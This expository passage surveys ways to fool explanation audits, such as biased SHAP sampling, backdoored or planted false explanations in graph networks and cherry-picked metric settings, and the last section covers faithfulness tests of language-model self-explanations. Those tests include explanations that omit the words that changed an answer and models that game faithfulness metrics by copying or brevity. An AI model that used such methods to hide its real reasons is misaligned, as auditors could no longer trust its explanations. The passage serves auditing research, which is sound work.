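SHAP can mislead even when nobody has altered the model. Suppose the bank approves every man but approves a woman only if she has a good income. Let $m = 1$ for a man and $i = 1$ for a good income, so the model is $f(m, i) = \max(m, i)$. An auditor uses SHAP to explain why the bank refused a woman with a low income, for whom $f(0, 0) = 0$, and takes a sample of men as the reference data.

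The woman differs only in sex from a man on a low income, so the explanation attributes the whole difference in output, −1, to sex and 0 to income.

Compared with a man on a good income, she differs in both features, so SHAP averages over the two orders in which they can change:

- **Sex first:** a woman with a good income still gets the loan, so sex contributes 0. Lowering the income then leads to a refusal, so income contributes −1.
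- **Income first:** a man with a low income still gets the loan, so income contributes 0. Changing the sex then leads to a refusal, so sex contributes −1.

Each feature averages −1/2. Suppose 80 per cent of the men in the bank's records have low incomes, and the auditor asks for a sample of 20.

| Sample of 20 men | Score for sex | Score for income | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative: 16 low incomes, 4 good | −0.90 | −0.10 | 20 |
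| Chosen by the bank: 2 low incomes, 18 good | −0.55 | −0.45 | 20 |

The bank has cut the score for sex by almost two fifths and made income look nearly as important as sex. The model approves all 20 men in both samples, so an auditor who checks only the outputs cannot tell the samples apart. Each score is a correct Shapley value for its sample, but the bank's assurance that the sample represents its male applicants is false.

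The trick works here because the effect of sex depends on income. If the model added a fixed bonus for men, sex would get the same score whichever men the bank chose.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a general attack. In its scenario, the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone and knows that the two groups fare differently. The company replies that legitimate differences between the groups explain the gap. To check, the auditor asks for a sample of full records from each group and runs SHAP on it. Privacy concerns prevent the company from sharing everyone's full records, which gives it an excuse to choose the sample.

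The company samples the disadvantaged group honestly. It then calculates $\phi_s(z_j)$, the score that the sensitive feature would get if person $j$ from the other group were the only reference, and gives each person a sampling weight $\omega_j$ by minimising

$$\beta \sum_j \omega_j\, \phi_s(z_j) + \lambda\, W(\omega)$$

$\beta$ is +1 or −1, whichever makes the honest sum positive, so minimising pushes the score towards zero. $W$ measures how far the weighted outputs have moved from the real ones, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the company is. Before sending anything, the company runs the auditor's likely statistical tests on its own samples and rejects any weighting that the tests would flag at least 10 per cent of the time.

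Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on four datasets, using samples of 200 records. The sensitive feature's score typically shrank by about 90 per cent on COMPAS and on a bank's marketing data, and by about half on census incomes and on Communities and Crime. In one census example, gender went from having the most negative score to sixth place. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection. Because the auditor independently calculates the scores from the sample, they also appear to confirm the company's account.

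They compared their method with an attack that Baniecki and Biecek published in 2022, the first to manipulate SHAP through its reference data. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines records and keeps the versions that work best. This can produce unrealistic records, and it does nothing to keep the outputs similar, so the auditor's tests systematically detected it. Their own method avoids both problems by choosing among real records.

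The newer attack still depends on the auditor having limited access to the data. In the worked example, it raises the share of men with good incomes from 20 to 90 per cent, which would be obvious to anyone who knew the incomes of all male applicants. An auditor who drew the sample personally would prevent the attack. Laberge and colleagues designed it only for the common version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features.

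### Owners, suppliers and outsiders

| Attack | Who has to carry it out | Could an outsider do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Whoever controls the model that answers queries | Only by replacing the model |
| Fine-tuning for false explanations | Whoever trains the model | Yes, as a supplier or by replacing the model |
| Counterfactual short cut | Whoever trains the model, plus someone who applies $\delta$ | Unlikely without the owner's help |
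| Explanation-aware backdoor | Whoever trains the model, plus someone who adds the trigger | Yes, as a supplier or by replacing the model |
| Biased reference sample | Whoever selects the records | Only with control over the selection |

The model's owner has the clearest motive for scaffolding, the counterfactual shortcut and the biased sample, since all three make an unfair model look fair. The owner also needs some knowledge of the audit, because a detector trained on LIME's queries fails against SHAP, and Slack and colleagues trained each counterfactual attack for a particular search method. They argue that it is often realistic to assume the owner has this knowledge, because auditors may have to publish their methods.

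An owner can also interfere after the model has produced its scores. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) presents attacks that shuffle outputs among people, and reports that they affect SHAP similarly to scaffolding. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) develops a version in which the attacker can make the changes harder to notice by setting how often the swaps occur.

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey the field and conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. The experiments support this conclusion for auditors who have only the explanations and whatever access the owner allows. They don't show that auditors with more access would also fail, since most of these manipulations left some trace that a different test could find.

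The owner of a backdoored model may be the victim of a supplier or an intruder. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it without further access. For example, if the trigger is an amount that ends in 37, a broker could activate the backdoor by asking for such an amount.

An outsider who can only contribute training records has a harder task. Noppel and Wressnegger described the use of poisoned data to manipulate explanations as an open question, and noted that surrounding a chosen case with poisoned records takes substantial resources even for a few cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) avoids this problem by splitting the attack into two steps. The attacker uses poisoned training data to plant a trigger that changes the prediction, then makes a separate small change to each input to repair the explanation. The attacker no longer has to control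 the training process, but must prepare every input individually.

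## Testing the quality metrics on explanations known to be wrong

An auditor who suspects that a bank has manipulated its explanations might score them with a faithfulness metric. The score is only useful if the metric gives false explanations low marks, which few researchers have checked. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers usually validate a metric against explanations that people have marked as correct, or by adding noise to explanations and checking whether the metric ranks the noisier ones lower. But agreement with people measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and a planted explanation can be false without being noisy.

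A more direct test is to build a model whose explanations are false by design and count how many of them the metric rejects. The metric also has to accept true explanations, since one that rejected everything would catch every false one.

### Randomising the model

An early version of this idea tested explanation methods rather than metrics. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether its heatmaps changed. The random network has learned nothing, so a method that produces the same heatmap for both networks can't be describing what the trained one learned.

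They randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in these tests, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. It failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

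For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible. Integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the input, so the bird's outline remains even when the gradient is noise.

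The randomisation test would detect the explainer that always returns (0, 1), because its output doesn't depend on the weights. It probably wouldn't detect the networks that Heo and colleagues fine-tuned to give false heatmaps, because those heatmaps depend on the weights. Randomising the weights would destroy the manipulation along with everything else the networks had learned.

Later papers disputed what passing or failing the test means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the results depend on the task. Each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset sits alone on a black background. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so the same heatmap could be right for both. They therefore built tasks in which the right heatmap had to change. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained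 one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the correct object, and the guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those for a random network. They concluded that the test may be too weak to show that one method is better than another.

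Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. Adebayo and colleagues had compared heatmaps partly by structural similarity, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between two maps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A noisy method therefore has an advantage, and the gradients of ReLU networks are known to resemble noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests a related effect, that random weights make the network less smooth and so add noise to its gradients.

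Binder and colleagues also argued that heatmaps should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random. Suppose the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a patch of lake in a photograph, $g$ can't either, whatever its weights, so a faithful explanation should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. This is a good objection to ranking methods by how much their maps change. It doesn't apply to the last stage of the test, where every layer is random and guided backpropagation's maps still barely changed.

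The best methods also differed between the two kinds of test. When Binder and colleagues blurred image regions in order of their scores, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients.

It is easy to design an explainer that passes both a stability test and a randomisation test without describing the model. The explainer could seed a random number generator with the model's weights, draw one random map and return that map for every input. It would be perfectly stable, and any change to the weights would produce an unrelated map. To expose this explainer, an evaluator would have to alter the inputs and check whether the model responds as the map implies.

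### An irrelevant node that encodes the answer

Azzolin and colleagues tested metrics of that kind on self-explaining graph neural networks. A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In the self-explaining version, the selector is an extractor $e$ that picks part of the graph $G$ as the explanation, and the predictor is a classifier $g$ that receives only that part:

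$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

In their main example, each graph has some red nodes, some blue nodes, exactly one green node and exactly one violet node. The task is to say whether there are more blue nodes than red. The following model is right every time:

- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "no" if it receives the green node and "yes" if it receives the violet one.

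For a graph with 40 red and 35 blue nodes, the extractor selects the green node and the classifier answers "no". The explanation is then "the green node", which appears in every graph and is irrelevant to the task. The extractor has done all the counting and encoded the result in its choice of node.

This explanation is also perfectly robust. Azzolin and colleagues point out that an attacker can't change it without changing which colour is in the majority, which would also change the prediction.

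A bank could use the same trick with fields that appear on every application. Its extractor could read the postcode, then select "income" to signal a refusal or "years in current job" to signal an approval. The classifier would decide based only on which field it received, ignoring the value in that field.

### Why training can favour the false explanation

Azzolin and colleagues proved that explanations like this can be optimal for five published designs, called GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. Their theorem has four conditions:

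- The correct label is a fixed function of the graph, with no randomness.
- There is one "anchor" node for each class, and every graph contains all of the anchors.
- The extractor is "hard", meaning that it gives each node either the top score or a fixed low score.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

Then there is an extractor that always selects the anchor for the correct class and a classifier that converts the anchor into a label, and together they achieve the lowest possible expected loss.

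SMGNN shows why. It is trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} p_u$$

plus a term that is zero when every score is 0 or 1. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}}$ is the classification error, $V$ is the set of nodes, $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, and $\lambda_1$ sets the penalty for long explanations. The graph with 40 red and 35 blue nodes has 77 nodes in total. Selecting the green node costs $\lambda_1/77$, and the classification error is zero. An honest explanation that selected all 40 red nodes would cost 40 times as much. The only cheaper choice is an empty explanation, which the theorem rules out. So the penalty that is meant to keep explanations short rewards the false one.

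A second theorem drops the requirement that the anchors appear in every graph and allows them to be groups of nodes. The uninformative groups then achieve a loss at least as low as an honest explanation does, if they are no larger. Both theorems show only that the loss does not penalize such solutions more than honest ones, not that training will find them.

### Planting false explanations

To create explanations that they knew to be false, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to produce them. The attacker picks an irrelevant set of nodes for each class and minimises

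$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clf}} + \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{u \in V} \mathrm{BCE}\bigl(e(G)_u,\; p^y_u\bigr)$$

$p^y_u$ is 1 for the nodes chosen to represent class $y$ and 0 for the others. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far the extractor's scores are from those targets. The attacker has to control the training, as the bank or its supplier would.

| Dataset | Task | Planted explanation |
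|---|---|---|
| RBGV | Are there more blue nodes than red? | The green or the violet node |
| MNISTsp | Which digit is in the image? | Background patches whose position encodes the digit |
| MUTAG | Does the molecule cause mutations? | Hydrogen or carbon atoms |
| SST2P | Is the text positive or negative? | A comma or a full stop |

Every text in SST2P has one comma and one full stop added as separate nodes, so neither can carry information about the sentiment.

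The attack targeted GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. DIR selects a fixed share of the nodes, and the theorem does not cover it. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score of at least 92 per cent, counting only graphs that the model classified correctly. The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, whose test texts differ from its training texts. The score was 59 per cent on the test texts and 96.5 per cent on texts like those in training.

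Accuracy was never more than 2 percentage points lower than with normal training. For DIR on MNISTsp it rose from 42 to 95 per cent, perhaps because the code in the explanation made the task easier to learn. A buyer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect manipulation.

In a further experiment, the researchers planted explanations that people would find convincing. They coloured two corner patches of each MNISTsp image to indicate the digit, as a stand-in for a protected attribute, and trained models to highlight only the digit and its surroundings. The explanations matched that target almost perfectly. Swapping the colours for those of another digit cut accuracy from about 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent for SMGNN and 3.4 per cent for GSAT, and blacking out the digit cut it to about 9 per cent. The models therefore relied on both the digit and the colours, but their explanations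 left out the colours.

### How many false explanations the metrics reject

The benchmark measures the share of planted explanations that a metric rejects. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if altering the rest of the graph changes the prediction, and a necessity metric rejects it if altering the explanation itself leaves the prediction unchanged. Each metric used up to 50 alterations per graph. The table gives the range across the three models, as percentages.

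| What the metric does | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything outside the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Removes random edges outside it (RFid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replaces the rest with part of another graph (Suf) | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Alters the extractor's scores (CF) | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
| Removes the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
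| Removes edges within the explanation, fixed number (Nec) | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – |
| Removes edges within the explanation, fixed probability (RFid+) | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – |
| Keeps the explanation and a random part of the rest (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

RFid− rejects almost nothing on RBGV because removing edges doesn't change how many red and blue nodes there are. Suf's figure is also low because it takes its replacement from another graph with the same label, which keeps the majority colour the same.

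Necessity metrics have a more basic problem with these models because the false explanation is necessary to the classifier, which uses the green node to decode the answer. Removing that node therefore always disturbs the prediction. In the earlier loan example, necessity exposed a false explanation that sufficiency had missed, but it can't do so reliably when the explanation is the classifier's input.

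EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, is the metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose. It considers every graph that contains the explanation $R$ and lies within the original graph $G$, and reports the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G),\, f(G')\bigr)$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. In practice, EST tries a random sample of these graphs. It always keeps the explanation, and it keeps each other node, and then each remaining edge, with a probability of one half.

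EST still missed about half of the false explanations in RBGV because random samples rarely change the prediction when one colour far outnumbers the other. With 40 red and 35 blue nodes, a random sample has a 24 per cent chance of containing more blue nodes than red, so 50 tries will almost certainly change the prediction. With 40 red and 10 blue nodes, the chance is about 3 in a million, and 50 tries will almost certainly fail. Allowing more tries raised EST's rejection rate to about 65 per cent for GSAT, but improved the other metrics little or not at all. Choosing the graphs deliberately should work much better. In the worked example, keeping only the green node and one blue node would change the model's answer at once.

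A high rejection rate could also mean that a metric is too strict. To check, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give explanations that contained everything needed for the prediction: all the nodes of the majority colour for RBGV, and the digit and its surroundings for MNISTsp. EST wrongly rejected 1 to 7 per cent of these explanations. Suf wrongly rejected 35 to 93 per cent, so its 99 per cent rejection rate on the planted MNISTsp explanations is not strong evidence that it can tell wrong explanations from correct ones.

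On RBGV, Suf even rejected more of the sound explanations (76 to 93 per cent) than of the false ones (0 to 3 per cent). For example, if the sound explanation is "these 40 red nodes" and the replacement comes from a graph with 60 red and 50 blue nodes, the altered graph has 40 red nodes and 50 blue ones, and the prediction changes.

### False explanations without an attacker

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the models without planting anything, though with settings chosen to encourage short explanations. Some of the models still learned to encode their answers in irrelevant nodes. On RBGV, DIR and SMGNN both highlighted green and violet nodes while reaching 98 and 99 per cent accuracy respectively. On MNISTsp, SMGNN highlighted background patches while reaching 87 per cent accuracy, and EST rejected 99.5 per cent of its explanations. On SST2P, DIR often highlighted punctuation and common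 words such as "the", and EST rejected about half of its explanations.

Other models produced good explanations on the same data. GSAT highlighted the digit in MNISTsp, and EST rejected only 2 per cent of GSAT's explanations. SMGNN picked out emotional words in SST2P. Whether a model produces degenerate explanations depends on its design, the dataset and the settings, and the researchers say that practitioners can't control the outcome. An auditor who finds a degenerate explanation therefore can't infer that anyone intended to deceive.

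EST also misses explanations that include too much. GSAT's explanation for every text in SST2P was the entire text, and EST rejected none of them because there was nothing outside the explanation to alter. An explanation that mixes the real reason with many irrelevant ones also passes. A bank could exploit this by listing almost every field on the form.

EST can also reject a true explanation because an altered graph is unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues would rather reject some true explanations than accept false ones. They had no explanations known to be sound for MUTAG or SST2P, so EST's false-alarm rate on those datasets is unknown. They also did not design their attack to evade EST. A provider who knew that the auditor would delete half the nodes could try to detect such graphs and respond to them differently, as scaffolding does with LIME's queries.

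### Choosing the settings that give the best score

The party that calculates a metric can also choose its settings. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same explanation can look highly faithful or highly unfaithful depending on which alterations the metric uses. In one test, changing the alterations used by the sufficiency metric moved GSAT from second to first of three models. The paper also finds that common necessity metrics don't penalise padding. When GSAT's explanations grew from 30 to 90 per cent of the graph, one such metric, RFid+, rose from 18 to 21, while the paper's own necessity metric fell from 54 to 34. The paper warns that a provider such as a bank could make its explanations look more faithful than they are by withholding the settings.

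Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested this on image classifiers. They replaced pixels a block at a time and scored explanations by the area under the resulting deletion curve, where lower is better. An evaluator must choose what replaces the pixels, and published studies use both random noise and blur. The table gives the scores of three methods on 1,000 MNIST images.

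| Explanation method | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. The model and the explanations are the same in both columns, so someone who wanted to promote LRP could report only the second column and call its setting standard.

Wickstrøm and colleagues turned this into two attacks. One searches for the settings that give a single method its best score, and the other for the settings that give a chosen method the greatest advantage over other methods. To keep the search realistic, they allowed only settings common in the literature: three block sizes, three kinds of replacement, and scores with or without normalisation. That makes 18 combinations, few enough to try them all.

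The single-method attack reduced LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86, but that drop overstates the attack's effect. Larger blocks give a curve with fewer points, which seems to reduce the area. In one comparison, the scores of all three methods fell by about half.

Changes in rank are better evidence. On chest X-rays, the researchers could make any of the three methods come first. On ImageNet photographs, gradients stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although in one case the three scores were within 0.8 of each other. So the settings sometimes decide which method comes first, and a reader who has seen only one setting can't tell whether they did.

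Their remedy, Mean Resilience Rank, uses all the acceptable settings at once. For each setting $a$ in the set $A$, it ranks the $M$ methods from 0 for the lowest score to $M-1$ for the highest, and then averages:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\mathrm{rank}_a(m)}{M}$$

Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and gradients 0.41, where lower is better. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP means very little.

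The ranking prevents anyone from reporting only one favourable setting, but someone still has to choose the settings in $A$. A provider could include several kinds of blur and only one kind of noise. The results also depend on which methods are compared, and the calculation takes a lot of computing when there are many methods and settings. Ranks only compare explanation methods with each other, so even if every method misreported the model, an auditor would still see one ranked first.

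### High scores for maps that people cannot read

Another way to get a high score is to design the explanation around the metric. Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, did this with a method called SHAPE. It covers a photograph with 6,000 random masks, each of which hides about 90 per cent of the image. A pixel's score is the average fall in the class probability over the masks that hide that pixel:

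$$N(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\bigl[f(I) - f(I \odot M) \,\big|\, M(\lambda) = 0\bigr]$$

where $I$ is the image, $M$ is a mask and $\lambda$ is the pixel.

They compared SHAPE with Grad-CAM and with RISE, an earlier method that also uses random masks but scores a pixel by the class probability when the pixel is visible. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores count as better.

| Network | Measure | Grad-CAM | RISE | SHAPE |
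|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Insertion | 0.684 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| ResNet50 | Deletion | 0.223 | 0.091 | 0.104 |
| ResNet101 | Insertion | 0.687 | 0.788 | 0.844 |
| ResNet101 | Deletion | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.088 |
| VGG16 | Insertion | 0.614 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| VGG16 | Deletion | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.101 |

SHAPE scores better than Grad-CAM in every row of the table and better than RISE in half of them. Yet most of its maps are blotches scattered over the picture, often outside the object. For a photograph of a rooster, SHAPE has better scores than Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM highlights an area that makes sense to a person and SHAPE doesn't.

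Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unreliable and that evaluation should match human opinion. Their evidence shows only that the maps look implausible to people. They themselves describe SHAPE as faithful to the model, and a network may well depend on scattered details that mean nothing to a person. If so, SHAPE's higher scores were correct. By contrast, the explanations of the MNISTsp models with coloured corners looked right to people but left out something the model needed, so a metric designed to match human opinion would have scored them higher.

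There is also a reason to doubt that the blotches come from the network. If $p$ is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible, and masking only ever lowers the class probability, then with exact averages

$$N(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathrm{RISE}(\lambda)$$

where the constant is the same for every pixel. Given the same masks, SHAPE and RISE should therefore rank the pixels identically, and insertion and deletion depend only on the ranking. Any difference between their maps has to come from the mask settings or from sampling error. Running SHAPE again with 6,000 new masks would help to separate these explanations, because blotches caused by sampling error would move.

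### Features that help the model without predicting the target

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object to removal tests for a different reason. They argue that these tests reward explanations for highlighting features unrelated to the target, which is the real-world outcome the model was trained to predict.

Suppose the bank's income figure includes a regional allowance that is unrelated to whether people repay. Repayment depends on income without the allowance, so a good model uses the postcode to work out the allowance and subtract it. In this example the postcode has no association with repayment, but the model predicts worse without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

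The simplest version in the paper is $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the target and $X_2$ is independent of it. The best linear model, $X_1 + X_2$, recovers $Y$ exactly and gives both features a weight of 1, although $X_2$ alone does not help predict $Y$.

In a second example, the two features have correlated noise, and only $X_1$ is related to the target. If the noise has variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the formula in the paper gives weights of 0.70 for $X_1$ and −0.71 for $X_2$, so the unrelated feature gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude.

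Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can all assign importance to suppressors, which are features that improve a model's predictions without being associated with the target. A deletion test then confirms the result, because removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate. Haufe and colleagues conclude that neither the methods nor the metrics distinguish suppressors from features associated with the target. They propose the statistical association property, which allows a feature a non-zero score only if it is associated with the target.

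The objection matters in an audit because a model that gives weight to sex may be using it to discriminate, or may be removing an effect of sex from some other field. Neither a high attribution score nor a deletion test distinguishes the two.

The deletion test is still right about the model. If the model is $X_1 + X_2$, changing $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed changes the output, so an explanation that gave $X_2$ no credit would be unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues accept that some users, such as a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, need to know which features the model uses. Azzolin and colleagues take a similar view of self-explaining graph networks, which are meant to show the features they rely on, whether or not those are the intended ones. Binder and colleagues also use occlusion to test whether an explanation matches the model's output, though they acknowledge that occlusion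 creates unrealistic images. A faithful explanation can therefore credit a suppressor, which is a reason not to read it as a statement about the world.

The association requirement and the removal tests catch different errors. The green node appears in every graph, so it has no association with the label, and the requirement would reject it even though several removal tests accept it. The requirement would also reject a true explanation that named a suppressor. It would accept "income" as an explanation from a bank that refused people on postcode alone, because income is associated with repayment.

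## Tests of explanations written by language models

A bank that uses a language model to decide on loans can also ask the model why it refused someone and put the answer in the refusal letter. The model generates this answer, called a self-explanation, in the same way as the decision. Gradients and SHAP calculate scores from the model with fixed formulas, but no formula ties a self-explanation to the decision, and the same training shapes both. If a bank rewarded its model for high faithfulness scores, the scores could therefore improve without the explanations becoming more accurate.

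Free text also leaves more room for error. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a highlight can only select parts of the input, while a written explanation can contain anything and is easier for people to understand. A letter could cite an unstable work history that appears nowhere on the form.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) separate two questions about such text. The first is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the model writes the reasoning before it answers. The second is whether the text correctly describes what determined the answer, which can be true even of an explanation written afterwards. The next few tests are about the second question.

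### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds one word to the input and runs the model again. If the new word changes the answer but the new explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation fails.

Siegel and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-72B, a large open language model. They gave it a text in which an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the matter. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model assigned 93.8 per cent to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which is plausible but doesn't mention "greyish",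 the word that changed the answer.

Let $I_i = 1$ if insertion $i$ changes the answer, and $E_i = 1$ if the explanation mentions the inserted word. The test score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention:

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{\sum_i E_i I_i}{\sum_i I_i}$$

The formula leaves out words that made no difference, so a model isn't penalized for mentioning them. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation mentions every inserted word and gets a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues call a metric $\alpha$-gameable if a model can score $\alpha$ even when its mentions are statistically independent of which words mattered. They prove that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset.

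The correlational version measures the correlation between $E$ and $I$ over all insertions, including those that change nothing. Suppose a tester inserts 100 words, and 10 of them change the answer.

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole input | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mention half the words at random | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0.5 | 0 |
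| Mention mostly influential words | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

A model can't raise its score by always mentioning the word, because mentions that never vary can't correlate with the word's influence. Siegel and colleagues prove that if the mentions are independent of the influence, the expected correlation is no more than zero. The original correlational test needs the model's probabilities to measure how far each word moved them. Their simplified version, phi-CCT, needs only the answers and the explanations, and its scores account for most of the variation in the original scores.

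Correlation has its own weakness because it depends on how rare the influential words are. If only 10 of 1,000 insertions mattered and the selective model in the table kept the same rates of mention, its correlation would fall from 0.56 to 0.23. On one dataset, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen's answer, so the test strongly favoured short explanations that mentioned very little. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose asking each model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned and take the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered.

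In a test of 75 models from 13 families, larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones in the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on every metric. But all the tasks were about common sense, where the most plausible reason for a correct answer is usually also the real one. A capable model could therefore score well by writing what a sensible person would write, without any access to how it reached the answer.

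The proof also does not rule out every misleading explanation. The tester inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained on the test could learn to mention nothing else. An explanation that calls the word "greyish" irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. Single insertions also miss redundant reasons. For the applicant with both a low income and a listed postcode, adding either fact to a form that already contains the other does not change the decision, so the test treats it as having no influence. Siegel and colleagues' most serious worry is that training could produce explanations that are faithful except where people would disapprove of the real reason. For example, a bank's model could truthfully report the effect of every adverb but never mention that it uses postcodes.

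### Training a model to disclose what changed its answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used the correlational idea as a training signal in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would average a reward of 0.5. For each prompt the model wrote 16 explanations, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded ones more likely.

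They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on two kinds of insertion: a random word, as in the counterfactual test, and a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The table gives the phi-CCT scores before and after training, first on new examples from the two training datasets and then on two datasets not used in training.

| Model and insertion | Same datasets | Other datasets |
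|---|---|---|
| Llama, hints | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Llama, random words | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |

Disclosure of hints improved greatly and carried over to other datasets, especially for Qwen. Disclosure of random words improved only on familiar datasets and stayed close to zero on the others, with a margin of error of about 0.07. The hints came from a short list of templates, so a model may have learned to detect phrases like "my teacher believes", which would work on any dataset.

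Transfer between the two kinds of insertion would be better evidence of a general ability. In the results table, Llama scored 0.178 on random words after training on hints, up from 0.048. The paper's text mistakenly describes this result as transfer from random words to hints, and uses it to argue that the model learned an abstract rule. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.057 on hints, up from 0.038.

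Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. To detect copying, they measured the share of an explanation's words that also appeared in the prompt. This share did not rise significantly for explanations that correctly mentioned an insertion. To detect withholding, they measured length and found that explanations became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, so brevity is rewarded. In a refusal letter, brevity may also remove reasons that the test never covered.

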